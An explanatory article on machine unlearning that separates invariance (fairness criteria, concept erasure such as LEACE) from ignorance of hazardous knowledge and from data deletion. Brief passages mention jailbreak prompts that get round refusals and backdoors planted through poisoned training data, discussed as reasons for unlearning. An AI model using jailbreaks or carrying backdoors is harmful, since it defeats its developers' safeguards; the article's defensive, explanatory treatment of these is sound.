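# Invariance and ignorance as two different goals of machine unlearning

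## How the word unlearning came to cover several goals

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that deals with removing something from a trained model. The field began in 2015 with the deletion of personal data. Researchers now also use the term for several other tasks, some of which have little in common beyond the idea that a model should lose something.

A company that uses a model to score job applicants' CVs may want it to ignore gender. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) recalls that Amazon gave up a recruitment model that had learned from years of mostly male hiring and marked down CVs with terms associated with women. A model meets the company's request if an applicant's gender doesn't affect the score or, on a stricter reading, if the model's internal encoding of a CV contains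 no trace of gender. Under either reading, the model may still contain a great deal of information about gender, including the history of women's employment.

The developer of a chat model, meanwhile, wants it not to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of such knowledge, including questions about research into making existing pathogens more transmissible or virulent. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful questions, but users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get round the refusals. This developer wants the model to lack the knowledge, so that even a successful jailbreak can't extract it, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the model treats men and women alike.

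The company wants *invariance*, meaning that the model's outputs or representations do not depend on a chosen attribute of the input. The developer wants *ignorance*, meaning that the model lacks certain knowledge and so cannot supply it even when someone tries to extract it.

### What a model holds after training

A model of this kind is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers are called weights. A large language model has billions of them. To set the weights, a training program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over the whole dataset. For the hiring model, the right answer is a task label such as "qualified". For a chat model, it is mostly the next word of a text. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, more specific dataset after its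 main training is finished. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes most unlearning methods for large models as a kind of fine-tuning whose objective is to remove something from the model instead of adding it.

Before producing an output, the model turns each input into a vector of numbers called a *representation*. None of the entries is labeled "gender", so to find out whether the vector encodes gender, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts gender from the representations alone. If the probe does much better than guessing, the representations contain information about gender in a form that later stages of the model could use.

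Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys ran a test of this sort on nine embedding models, programs that turn a text into such a vector. They used 24,000 synthetic CV profiles, balanced between men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time. Their classifier, which also received a few structured fields such as education and experience, got the gender right for 97% to 99.5% of the original biographies, which contained names and pronouns. With names, pronouns and titles removed, it was still right for 75% to 80%, presumably from word choice and other indirect cues. The figures for real CVs may differ, but removing words like "she" from the input would not make the company's model blind to gender.

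Gender varies from one CV to the next, so a probe can compare the two groups. Knowledge about pathogens, such as a laboratory protocol, is a property of the model rather than of the prompt. If the model has it, it is stored somewhere in the weights and comes out only when a prompt calls for it.

### The right to be forgotten

The founders of the field had neither request in mind. In 2014 the European Union's highest court issued its "right to be forgotten" ruling, which let people ask search engines to remove certain results about them. Google had removed more than 170,000 links by October of that year and received more than 250,000 requests by July 2015, according to Lehigh Engineering's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*.

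In 2015, Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* for the problem of removing data from a trained model, which is harder than removing a link from an index. Privacy was only one of their reasons. An attacker might plant misleading samples in a malware detector's training data, and their influence would have to be removed before the detector was useful again. The data might also just be wrong. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search.

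The obvious remedy is to delete the records and train again from scratch. Cao and Yang took this as the ideal and looked for a faster way to get the same result. They rewrote learning algorithms to depend on the training data only through a small number of sums. A simple spam filter, for example, uses the number of spam messages that contain a given word and the total number of spam messages. To remove a message's influence, the filter subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the probabilities, which gives exactly the filter that retraining would have produced. For one malware detector, this method cut the time from over a day to less than a second.

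Their measure of success, *completeness*, is the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and the retrained system give the same prediction. The prediction doesn't have to be correct, so repeating the retrained system's mistakes counts towards completeness.

The method of storing sums works only for rather structured algorithms, and deletion was soon needed for others too. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an e-mail from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn their data. By then researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. If a diagnostic model has learned from *n* patients and one of them withdraws, the model should afterwards look as if it had learned from only the other *n* − 1. Retraining achieves this for any learning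 algorithm, so the only difficulty is the amount of computation it takes.

Ginart and colleagues also distinguish deletion from privacy. In their example, a procedure that printed its entire dataset could still support deletion, as long as it left out the withdrawn record the next time. Deletion concerns where a model's contents came from and does not limit what the model may reveal.

### The definition of data deletion

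Two terms fix the task. The *forget set* contains the examples whose influence has to go, and the *retain set* contains the rest of the training data. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, gave the goal a form that later authors have widely used. It borrows from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a published result may depend on one person's data. In the notation of Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, an algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset $D$, every forget set $S$ and every set $R$ of possible outcomes,

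$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm, and $\mathcal{A}(D)$ is the weights of the original model. $D \setminus S$ is the retain set, and $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$ is the weights of the *reference model*, which is trained from scratch on the retain set. The unlearning algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ starts from the original weights and may use the forget set $S$ and the dataset $D$. $R$ is any set of possible weight settings. For any choice of $R$, the inequalities compare how often each procedure produces weights in $R$.

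The probabilities are needed because training involves chance. It starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two retrainings on the same data end with different weights. Unlearning therefore has to produce the same distribution of models as retraining, rather than match one particular retrained model.

ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ as a ratio. With ε = 0.1, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105. If retraining lands in $R$ 20% of the time, unlearning may land there at most about 22.1% of the time, plus δ. δ (delta) is a small allowance on top, and it matters most for telltale outcomes. Take an $R$ that retraining never reaches: the right-hand side of the second inequality shrinks to δ, so unlearning may end up there with probability δ at most. When both numbers are zero, the two distributions are identical, which is the exact deletion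 that Ginart and colleagues had defined.

In the original version by Neel and colleagues, the comparison covers only the model that the company publishes. The company may keep a secret internal state for use in later deletions, and that state may still contain traces of the deleted record. Neel and colleagues call an algorithm *perfect* if the guarantee extends to everything the algorithm saves.

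None of this requires the model to get the deleted examples wrong. Suppose a photographer withdraws one photograph of a cat from a training set that contains thousands of cats. A model that never saw the photograph will almost certainly label it "cat", because it has learned about cats from the others. An unlearned model should therefore also label it "cat", and a method that changes the label to "dog" has moved the model away from the reference model. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss the opposite case, a picture of a cat that carries the label "chair". A model will predict "chair" only if it has memorised that picture, so here deletion does change the prediction. Unlearning has to remove whatever the model learned from the forget set and could not have learned from the rest of the data.

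### How the word spread

The word "unlearning" was also used early on for removing bias, separately from its use for deleting data. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs of film actors. Because the women in the dataset tended to be younger than the men, the network guessed too low for women and too high for men. Their remedy, "joint learning and unlearning", trains the network to predict age while pushing its representation towards one from which a classifier cannot tell gender. They took the idea from domain adaptation, which aims to make a model work on data from a new source. They mention the EU's data protection law for the right to know the rationale behind an automated decision, not for the right to erasure.

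Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) used the word in the same way in *Learning Not to Learn*. They coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour indicated the digit during training, and then had the network unlearn colour. They remark that removing information is also called unlearning because it is the opposite of learning. Both teams kept all the photographs and digits in their training sets and aimed to remove only the dependence on an attribute.

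Later papers kept this usage. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) applied both teams' methods to diagnosing melanoma from skin images and noted that these methods are often called unlearning. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022) took a similar approach to recommender systems, with gender as the attribute to be unlearned.

The word then came to cover much more as people applied it to large language models. Developers train these models on text from all over the internet, some of it private, copyrighted, toxic or dangerous. They often want to remove a subject but can identify only a handful of examples of it. Liu points out that even finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion words of training text is a lot of work. Liu sorts the motives for unlearning into two groups. *Access revocation* covers private and copyrighted data that somebody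 wants back, and *model correction* covers toxicity, bias, and stale or dangerous knowledge. The hiring company and the developer of the chat model both want model correction.

By 2026, Triantafillou and colleagues' list also includes artistic styles and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in the training data to make a model misbehave when the trigger appears. Backdoors resemble the planted malware samples that worried Cao and Yang, except that the defender may have found only some of the bad examples and wants to remove the effect of all of them.

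Once the word covered this much, papers began to list its different uses together. Li and colleagues list erasing gender, harmful behaviours and fictional universes as recent forms of unlearning, but add that nobody had shown that these methods eliminate scientific knowledge that enables malicious use. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) cites the view that removing bias is one of the main applications of unlearning in language models.

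Methods developed for one goal have also been adapted for another. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) applied a technique that others had developed for safety and privacy to gender bias. A model asked who often has trouble paying back a loan may favour "women" over "men". Merely suppressing the stereotyped answer can give the model the opposite bias, so they added a term to the training objective that penalises any gap between the probabilities of the two answers.

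"Unlearning" first referred to data deletion, which is thus a third goal beside invariance and ignorance. Triantafillou and colleagues would rename this goal "untraining", while Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "unlearning" for it. The standard for deletion is always a model retrained on the retain set, and meeting that standard would do little to fulfil either of the opening requests. If the company deletes one applicant's CV, its model can still tell men from women about as well as before. The developer's model may still have a virology protocol after one paper describing it is deleted, because another paper in the dataset may contain the same protocol.

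## What it means for outputs not to depend on an attribute

The hiring company can't use retraining as its standard, so it needs a condition on how the model treats applicants. Researchers on algorithmic fairness have proposed several, and a small example shows that they conflict.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 30 of the women and 60 of the men are qualified. Let $Z$ be an applicant's gender, $W$ the true task label (qualified or not) and $\hat W$ the model's decision. A perfect classifier selects exactly the 90 qualified applicants, which means it selects 60% of the men and 30% of the women. The output therefore seems to depend on gender, but in another sense it doesn't, because the classifier selects every qualified applicant regardless of gender.

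### Equal selection rates

*Demographic parity*, or statistical parity, is the condition that both groups have the same selection rate:

$$\Pr[\hat W = 1 \mid Z = \text{woman}] = \Pr[\hat W = 1 \mid Z = \text{man}]$$

This can be shortened to $\hat W \perp Z$, which means that the decision is statistically independent of gender. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines this independence with a tolerance ε, the largest gap allowed between the groups' probabilities for any set of outcomes. The perfect classifier has a gap of 0.3.

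They also point out that under exact parity, a decision reveals nothing about a person's group. For someone who knows only that the perfect classifier selected an applicant, the chance that the applicant is a woman falls from one half to one third, whereas under parity it would stay at one half. Parity removes the decision's dependence on gender by every route, including the many indirect signs a CV may contain, which Dwork and colleagues call redundant encodings. Because the condition doesn't involve $W$, a company can also apply it without trusting its records of who was qualified.

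Parity causes errors in this pool even if the company knows exactly who is qualified. Suppose it selects a share $r$ of each group. It makes at least $|100r - 30|$ errors among the women and $|100r - 60|$ among the men. For any $r$ between 30% and 60% these add up to 30, and outside that range they add up to more. Selecting 30% of each group rejects 30 qualified men, selecting 60% accepts 30 unqualified women, and selecting 45% rejects 15 qualified men and accepts 15 unqualified women. Parity therefore means a wrong decision on at least 15% of applicants, however good the model is.

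The company could do much worse and still satisfy parity, for example by selecting 45 qualified men and 45 of the 70 unqualified women. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that does this on purpose, to build a case that women aren't worth hiring. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that it can also happen without malice when the training data contain few examples from one group. They also object that parity rules out the perfect classifier, which they think hardly anyone would call discriminatory.

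### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed *equalized odds* instead. Here the decision may depend on gender only through the true label:

$$\Pr[\hat W = 1 \mid Z = \text{woman}, W = w] = \Pr[\hat W = 1 \mid Z = \text{man}, W = w] \quad \text{for } w = 0, 1$$

or $\hat W \perp Z \mid W$. Qualified women and qualified men have the same chance of selection, and so do unqualified women and unqualified men. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, makes this demand only for the qualified. The perfect classifier always satisfies both.

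An imperfect classifier can also satisfy them. For example, a classifier that selects 80% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants, whatever their gender, selects 31 women and 52 men and makes 29 errors. The best parity rule makes 30, even though it was based on perfect knowledge of who was qualified.

| Rule | Women selected | Men selected | Errors | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
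| Perfect classifier | 30 | 60 | 0 | no | yes |
| Best rule that selects 45% of each group | 45 | 45 | 30 | yes | no |
| Selects 80% of qualified, 10% of unqualified | 31 | 52 | 29 | no | yes |
| Lottery with a 45% chance for everyone | 45 | 45 | 99 | yes | yes |

The lottery's figures are averages. A lottery is the only kind of rule that satisfies both equalized odds and equal selection rates in this pool. Let $t$ be the chance of selection for a qualified applicant and $u$ the chance for an unqualified one. Equalized odds requires $t$ and $u$ each to be the same for both genders, so the selection rates are $0.3t + 0.7u$ for women and $0.6t + 0.4u$ for men. These rates are equal only if $t = u$, which means that qualified and unqualified applicants have the same chance of selection.

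To measure how much profit the conditions cost a lender, Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the attribute. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has more than an 82% chance of not defaulting. The lender made 99.3% of the largest possible profit with one threshold for everyone, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalized odds reduced profit because the scores predicted default less well for some groups, and the lender had to classify everybody as badly as the hardest group to predict. Hardt and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because the lender bears the cost and, unlike borrowers, can pay for better data.

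The lender in this study meets the fairness conditions by setting a different threshold for each race, so its rule uses race to make the outcome independent of race. Statistical independence is a property of a rule's results, and we can infer little from it about the rule's inputs.

Equalized odds also has drawbacks. The 80-and-10 classifier selects 31 women, of whom 24 (77%) are qualified, and 52 men, of whom 48 (92%) are qualified. An employer who knew these figures would have some reason to trust a selected woman less than a selected man. *Calibration* requires the two percentages to be equal. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) cites theorems showing that calibration, equalized odds and parity can't all hold except in unusual cases, such as when the groups have equal rates of qualification.

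A more basic worry is that the label may be wrong. Suppose 60 of the 100 women were qualified, but past assessors recorded only 30 of them as qualified. A model that exactly reproduces the records satisfies equalized odds with respect to them, but it turns away 30 qualified women. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of arrest records, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Hardt and colleagues accept that equalized odds is only as reliable as the label.

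Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on any test of this type, which two hypothetical lenders illustrate. The first lender's best score combines an applicant's financial record with the language spoken at home, which predicts repayment only because it indicates the applicant's group. Many people would call that profiling. The second lender's best score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between groups but is the only thing that repayment depends on. Hardt and colleagues constructed numerical versions of the two cases in which the joint statistics of score, group and repayment are identical. A test that uses only those three quantities must therefore give the same result for both, and telling them apart requires knowing what causes what. Both scores violate equalized odds, and correcting the wealth-based score means subtracting a term for group membership.

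### The same applicant with a different gender

*Counterfactual invariance* brings in the causes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write $X(z)$ for the input that would have existed if the attribute had been $z$ and all else had stayed fixed. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z'$$

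except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. When $Z$ is something like gender or race, this is the counterfactual fairness that Kusner and colleagues had defined four years earlier. Parity and equalized odds compare groups, whereas this condition compares each applicant with another version of the same applicant.

"All else" excludes the features that the attribute influences. Gender, for example, influences a person's job opportunities, as *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out. Kusner and colleagues therefore start from a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature arises from the attribute and from unobserved background factors. They infer the background factors from the actual person, switch the attribute, and recompute everything that depends on it. A woman's male counterpart may have had a different career, so replacing "she" with "he"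 in her CV only roughly approximates his.

"Counterfactual Fairness" illustrates this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges by the colour of the car overcharges members of that race, even though it doesn't use race in the calculation. If $X = Z + U$, where $X$ is the taste for red, $Z$ is race and $U$ is aggression, then the fair price depends on $U = X - Z$, which the insurer can't calculate without knowing race.

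Whether the perfect classifier in the hiring example is counterfactually invariant depends on why 30 women and 60 men are qualified, which can't be inferred from the numbers.

Perhaps women had less access to the training that the job requires. Then some unqualified women would have been qualified had they been men, and the classifier's answer would change for them, so it is not counterfactually invariant. Kusner and colleagues conclude that even a perfect prediction of the true label is unfair when the attribute is a cause of that label. Veitch and colleagues proved that a counterfactually invariant model satisfies demographic parity in a structure like this, where the contents of the CV determine the label and nothing has filtered the sample. To use such a model, the company would have to accept the 30 errors.

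But perhaps women in general are qualified as often as men, and many qualified women never applied. In that case, gender has no effect on any applicant's qualifications. A perfect classifier is then invariant to gender, provided it infers qualifications from parts of the CV that gender doesn't affect. Under some further assumptions, invariance here implies equalized odds. If the assessors' records were wrong, as with the 30 overlooked women, counterfactual fairness again coincides with parity, as Anthis and Veitch show.

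*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two criteria are basically the same. These theorems support that claim for some causal structures, but not for the pool with the missing women.

The theorems matter in practice because nobody observes the counterfactual $X(z')$ for a real applicant. A developer can only enforce the group condition that the causal structure implies and hope that invariance follows. Veitch and colleagues show that this condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. For example, a model could favour men in half of all cases and women in the other half, and the group averages could still be equal. Anthis and Veitch show that the condition and invariance are equivalent if no causal effects happen to cancel out.

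Veitch and colleagues tested the approach in 2021 on BERT, an early language model, which they trained to predict the scores of Amazon clothing reviews. To create an irrelevant attribute, they added a string of x's to the words "the" and "a" in some reviews, then switched the attribute to see whether the prediction changed. Equalized odds is in theory the better condition for this data because the score shapes the text. Training with a penalty for violating equalized odds reduced the share of predictions that changed to 1.4%. The best result with a parity penalty was 2.8%, and a parity penalty strong enough to help also hurt accuracy. In another test on the reviews, where the attribute was positive or negative sentiment, the mismatched parity penalty made the model more sensitive to changed adjectives than training without a penalty did.

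Counterfactual invariance has support in US law. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), as Anthis and Veitch recount, the Supreme Court held that a racial disparity in outcomes wasn't enough to prove discrimination, and asked for evidence that race had affected the outcome. Counterfactual invariance can also improve accuracy. If a correlation between gender and qualification comes from how a dataset was assembled, a model that relies on it will perform badly on other data. Anthis and Veitch tested this on census income data with a simulated attribute. On a sample with a selection bias, an ordinary predictor was right 87.7% of the time and the counterfactually fair one 86.1%. On unbiased data, the ordinary predictor was right 85.7% of the time and the fair one 86.6%. The gain is small, but it shows that fairness doesn't always reduce accuracy.

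The condition's weak point is its counterfactual. Anthis and Veitch ask what it would mean for Bob, a Black defendant, to have been White. He might have been born to White parents, or his parents might have been, and in either case he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) also argues that the definition means nothing until somebody chooses which alternative worlds count. Data can't settle the choice because, as Kusner and colleagues acknowledge, infinitely many causal models fit the same observations. When they predicted first-year grades for 21,790 American law students, they treated test scores and earlier grades as biased by race and sex, and based one of their predictors on an unobserved quantity they called knowledge. Its typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a predictor that used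 all features. Whether the larger error is worth accepting depends on whether one believes their model of knowledge.

### Outputs and representations

All three conditions can apply to the model's internal representation $H$ as well as to its decision. The parity version, $H \perp Z$, is the stricter of the two readings of the company's request. Under it, no probe of any kind can predict gender from $H$ better than chance.

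Invariance of the representation implies invariance of the output. The reason is the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. If the model computes $\hat W$ from $H$ alone, then

$$I(Z; \hat W) \le I(Z; H)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, which is zero exactly when the two are independent. Later stages of the model can rearrange or discard what $H$ contains about gender, but they have no source from which to add to it. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from representations, uses the inequality in this way. If $I(Z;H)$ is zero, so is $I(Z;\hat W)$. Applied separately to qualified and unqualified applicants, the argument carries equalized odds from representation to output too. It fails if gender reaches the decision by another route, as race does for a lender with a separate threshold for each group.

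A model's output need not depend on an attribute that its embeddings encode. For example, a model may encode gender in one entry of a CV's embedding but give that entry no weight when computing a hiring score. So a probe that recovers gender from the embeddings doesn't show that the score would differ between women and men.

A company that controls the final decision may need only the output condition. If it shares its vectors with others, it has reason to want the representation itself to be invariant, because otherwise any recipient can train a new classifier that does use the gender entry. When the representation is invariant, the inequality applies to every classifier built on it.

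But full invariance of the representation is incompatible with a perfect hiring model in this pool. Suppose $H$ contains only whether the applicant is qualified. Guessing "man" for the 90 qualified applicants and "woman" for the other 110 is right for 60 men and 70 women, or 65% of the pool. Removing all information about gender from $H$ would therefore also remove some of the information about qualification.

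*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls guessing the attribute from the label *imputation*. It separates this from *conditional leakage*, which is what the representation reveals about the attribute among people with the same label. In one example, a hospital shares encoded chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. Patients with a collapsed lung more often have a chest tube, so the diagnosis by itself hints at the tube. The hospital can only hope to hide what else the encoding reveals about the tube. The paper also proves that, for linear predictors, the conflict between parity and equalized odds applies to representations too. When label and attribute are associated, no representation can meet both conditions and keep any linear signal about the label.

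### A fixed model and varying inputs

Whether a model meets these conditions depends as much on the applicants it sees as on the model itself. If 60 women and 60 men are qualified among the next 200 applicants, the perfect classifier satisfies demographic parity without any change to its weights. *The Fairness Field Guide* notes that most fairness criteria are properties of the joint distribution of attribute, target and classification. Counterfactual invariance also requires a causal model, but it too holds the classifier fixed and varies the attribute across inputs.

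None of these conditions refers to the information stored in the model. A model that rejects every applicant satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and counterfactual invariance, regardless of what its weights contain. Even invariance of the representation only constrains how the model encodes applicants.

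## How concept erasure works and what it guarantees

*Concept erasure* means editing representations so that a predictor can no longer recover a chosen attribute from them. A company could use it to remove gender from its CV vectors, and not only from its decisions. For *linear* predictors, which compute a weighted sum of a vector's entries, an exact solution that takes little compute has existed since 2023. For all other predictors, the guarantees are weaker or require stronger assumptions.

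### Two forerunners

*Adversarial training* is applied while the model is still learning. A second, smaller network, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the main network's representations. Gradient reversal then shifts the main network's weights in the direction that increases the adversary's errors. Training continues until the adversary does no better than guessing, but that result applies only to this adversary. As *LEACE* recounts, Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that a new adversary trained on the finished representations could often recover the attribute.

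*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), from 2020, edits the vectors the model produces but not the model itself. It first trains a linear classifier to predict gender from these vectors. The classifier's weights define a direction, and a CV's position along that direction is its gender score. INLP subtracts each vector's component along this direction, so the classifier now gives every CV the same score. A new classifier may still be able to predict gender from what remains, so INLP repeats these steps until new classifiers do no better than guessing.

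INLP can take many rounds, and each one may remove something useful. In a test on BERT, whose vectors have 768 entries, *LEACE* used parts of speech (noun, verb and so on, 18 in all) as the concept to erase. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict a word's part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, after which linear classifiers could do no better than that guess.

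### Linear guardedness

That method starts from a definition. Here $X$ is the representation (earlier it was the input), $Z$ is an attribute coded as 1 or 0, and $p$ is the share of people with $Z = 1$. A *loss* is a penalty for a prediction, such as the squared error. $X$ *guards* $Z$ against a class of predictors if no predictor in the class has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which ignores $X$.

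*Linear guardedness* is the case where the predictors are the linear scores $a^\top x + b$. It requires, for every convex loss $L$,

$$\inf_{a,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(a^\top X + b,\ Z)\big] = \inf_{b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(b,\ Z)\big]$$

A loss is *convex* if the loss of an average of predictions never exceeds the average of their losses. Squared error and the logarithmic loss used to train most classifiers are convex, but the number of wrong decisions is not.

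*LEACE* proves that three conditions are equivalent:

1. $X$ linearly guards $Z$.
2. Both groups have the same mean vector: $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 1] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 0]$.
3. Every entry of $X$ has zero covariance with $Z$.

Equal means are enough because, for any linear predictor, some constant guess does at least as well. If the loss is convex, replacing each person's score with the average for their group can't raise the expected loss. Since the score is linear, two groups with equal mean vectors also have equal average scores, so the replacement gives everyone the same score, which is the constant guess.

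For the converse, start from the best constant guess under the logarithmic loss and put a tiny weight on entry $X_i$. The expected loss changes at the rate $-\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z)$. Unless that covariance is zero, a small weight of the right sign lowers the loss, and the constant guess was not the best after all. The second and third conditions are the same fact in two forms, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z) = p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=0]\big)$$

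INLP searches for gender information by training one classifier after another. The theorem makes this search unnecessary, because a linear predictor trained on a convex loss can detect gender if and only if the average representations of the two gender groups differ.

### The formula

It remains to make the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. Let $\mu$ be the mean of $X$, $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, and $c$ the vector of covariances between the entries of $X$ and $Z$. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces each vector $x$ with

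$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\, P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}\,(x - \mu)$$

where $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the line through $\Sigma^{-1/2}c$. Read from right to left, the formula has three steps:

1. *Whitening.* Subtract the mean and multiply by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. The entries of the new vector are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
2. *Projection.* Pick out the part of the whitened vector that lies along the one direction in which the group means differ.
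3. *Unwhitening.* Multiply by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ to return to the original units, and subtract the result from $x$.

For a yes-or-no attribute the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c$$

The numerator is an ordinary least-squares regression's prediction of $Z$ from $x$, minus the average prediction. The vector $c$ points from one group's mean towards the other's. LEACE moves each vector parallel to the line between the two means, by an amount proportional to the numerator. Fitting the formula requires a sample of CVs with known genders, but the fitted formula also works on new CVs with no gender recorded.

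Whitening matters when the entries correlate with each other. In an example from the paper's appendix, $X_1$ and $Z$ are independent coin flips with values $+1$ and $-1$, and $X_2 = X_1 + Z$. Only $X_2$ correlates with $Z$. Setting $X_2$ to zero would remove that correlation, but it would change the vectors by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces $X_2$ with $X_1$, which also gives both groups the same mean. This keeps the part of $X_2$ that is independent of $Z$, and the average squared distance is only 1. *LEACE* proves that no other edit of the form "multiply by a matrix and add a constant" achieves linear guardedness with a smaller average squared change.

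### What remains after the edit

A second example shows how much information about $Z$ can remain when this guarantee holds. Suppose the vector $(X_1, X_2)$ has four equally likely values. $X_1$ is $+1$ if $Z = 1$ and $-1$ if $Z = 0$. $X_2$ is $3$ or $-3$ if $Z = 1$, and $1$ or $-1$ if $Z = 0$.

| $Z$ | Original vector | After LEACE | $X_2$ above 2? | Size of $X_2$ above 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
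| 1 | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | yes | yes |
| 1 | (1, −3) | (0, −3) | no | yes |
| 0 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | no | no |
| 0 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | no | no |

The overall mean is $(0, 0)$. The entries are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 5, and $c = (0.5,\ 0)$. Whitening divides $X_2$ by $\sqrt{5}$, the projection picks out the first entry, and unwhitening restores the scale. LEACE therefore sets $X_1$ to 0 and leaves $X_2$ unchanged. Both groups now have mean $(0, 0)$. A linear probe trained on these four points with the logarithmic loss gives each point a probability of one half, because any weight that raises the score of $(0, 3)$ lowers the score of $(0, -3)$ by the same amount.

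Yet the rule "$X_2$ above 2", a linear score with a cut-off, identifies $Z$ correctly for three of the four vectors. Training on a convex loss never finds this rule because the loss heavily penalizes the badly wrong score for $(0, -3)$, whereas a count of errors treats all mistakes alike. The absolute value of $X_2$, a nonlinear function, reveals $Z$ every time. The edit has destroyed no information here, since the four values of $X_2$ are distinct and each one determines $X_1$.

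*LEACE* lists another equivalent condition, that every linear classifier exhibits "statistical parity". The phrase usually means equal selection rates, but Appendix C defines it more narrowly, as an equal *average score* in both groups. A company that hires everyone above a cut-off can meet this definition and still hire from the groups at different rates. For example, if the score is $X_2$, the average is 0 in both groups, but a cut-off at 2 selects half of the people with $Z = 1$ and nobody with $Z = 0$.

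A stricter definition closes this gap. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, also define guardedness by accuracy: no linear rule with a cut-off may identify the attribute more than ε more often than the best constant guess. When the groups are of equal size, this does limit selection rates. A rule that selects a share $s_1$ of one group and $s_0$ of the other is also a detector of the attribute, and it is right with probability

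$$\tfrac{1}{2}s_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - s_0) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(s_1 - s_0)$$

so the selection rates can differ by at most 2ε. (Their theorem has 4ε because it adds up the gaps for selection and rejection.) In the example ε is 0.25 and the gap is 0.5, exactly at the limit. But LEACE doesn't enforce this version. Whoever uses its output for decisions with a cut-off has to measure the selection rates separately.

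### Biographies and language models

The main fairness test in *LEACE* used a public collection of short biographies, each with the person's gender and profession. BERT turned each biography into a vector, LEACE removed gender, and a classifier predicted the profession. Logistic regression could no longer recover gender from the vectors, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The paper measured bias by comparing true positive rates for women and men, such as the share of female nurses and the share of male nurses whom the classifier recognises as nurses. The edit reduced the typical gap between women and men across professions (a root mean square) from 0.198 to 0.084. It also reduced the correlation between the gap and the share of women in each profession from 0.867 to 0.392.

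When the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158, so only about a third of the improvement remained. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because LEACE equalises the means of all women and all men, while the true positive rate gap compares women and men within one profession, where their means may still differ. A refitted classifier can use that difference, so 0.158 is the more realistic figure for a company that shares its vectors.

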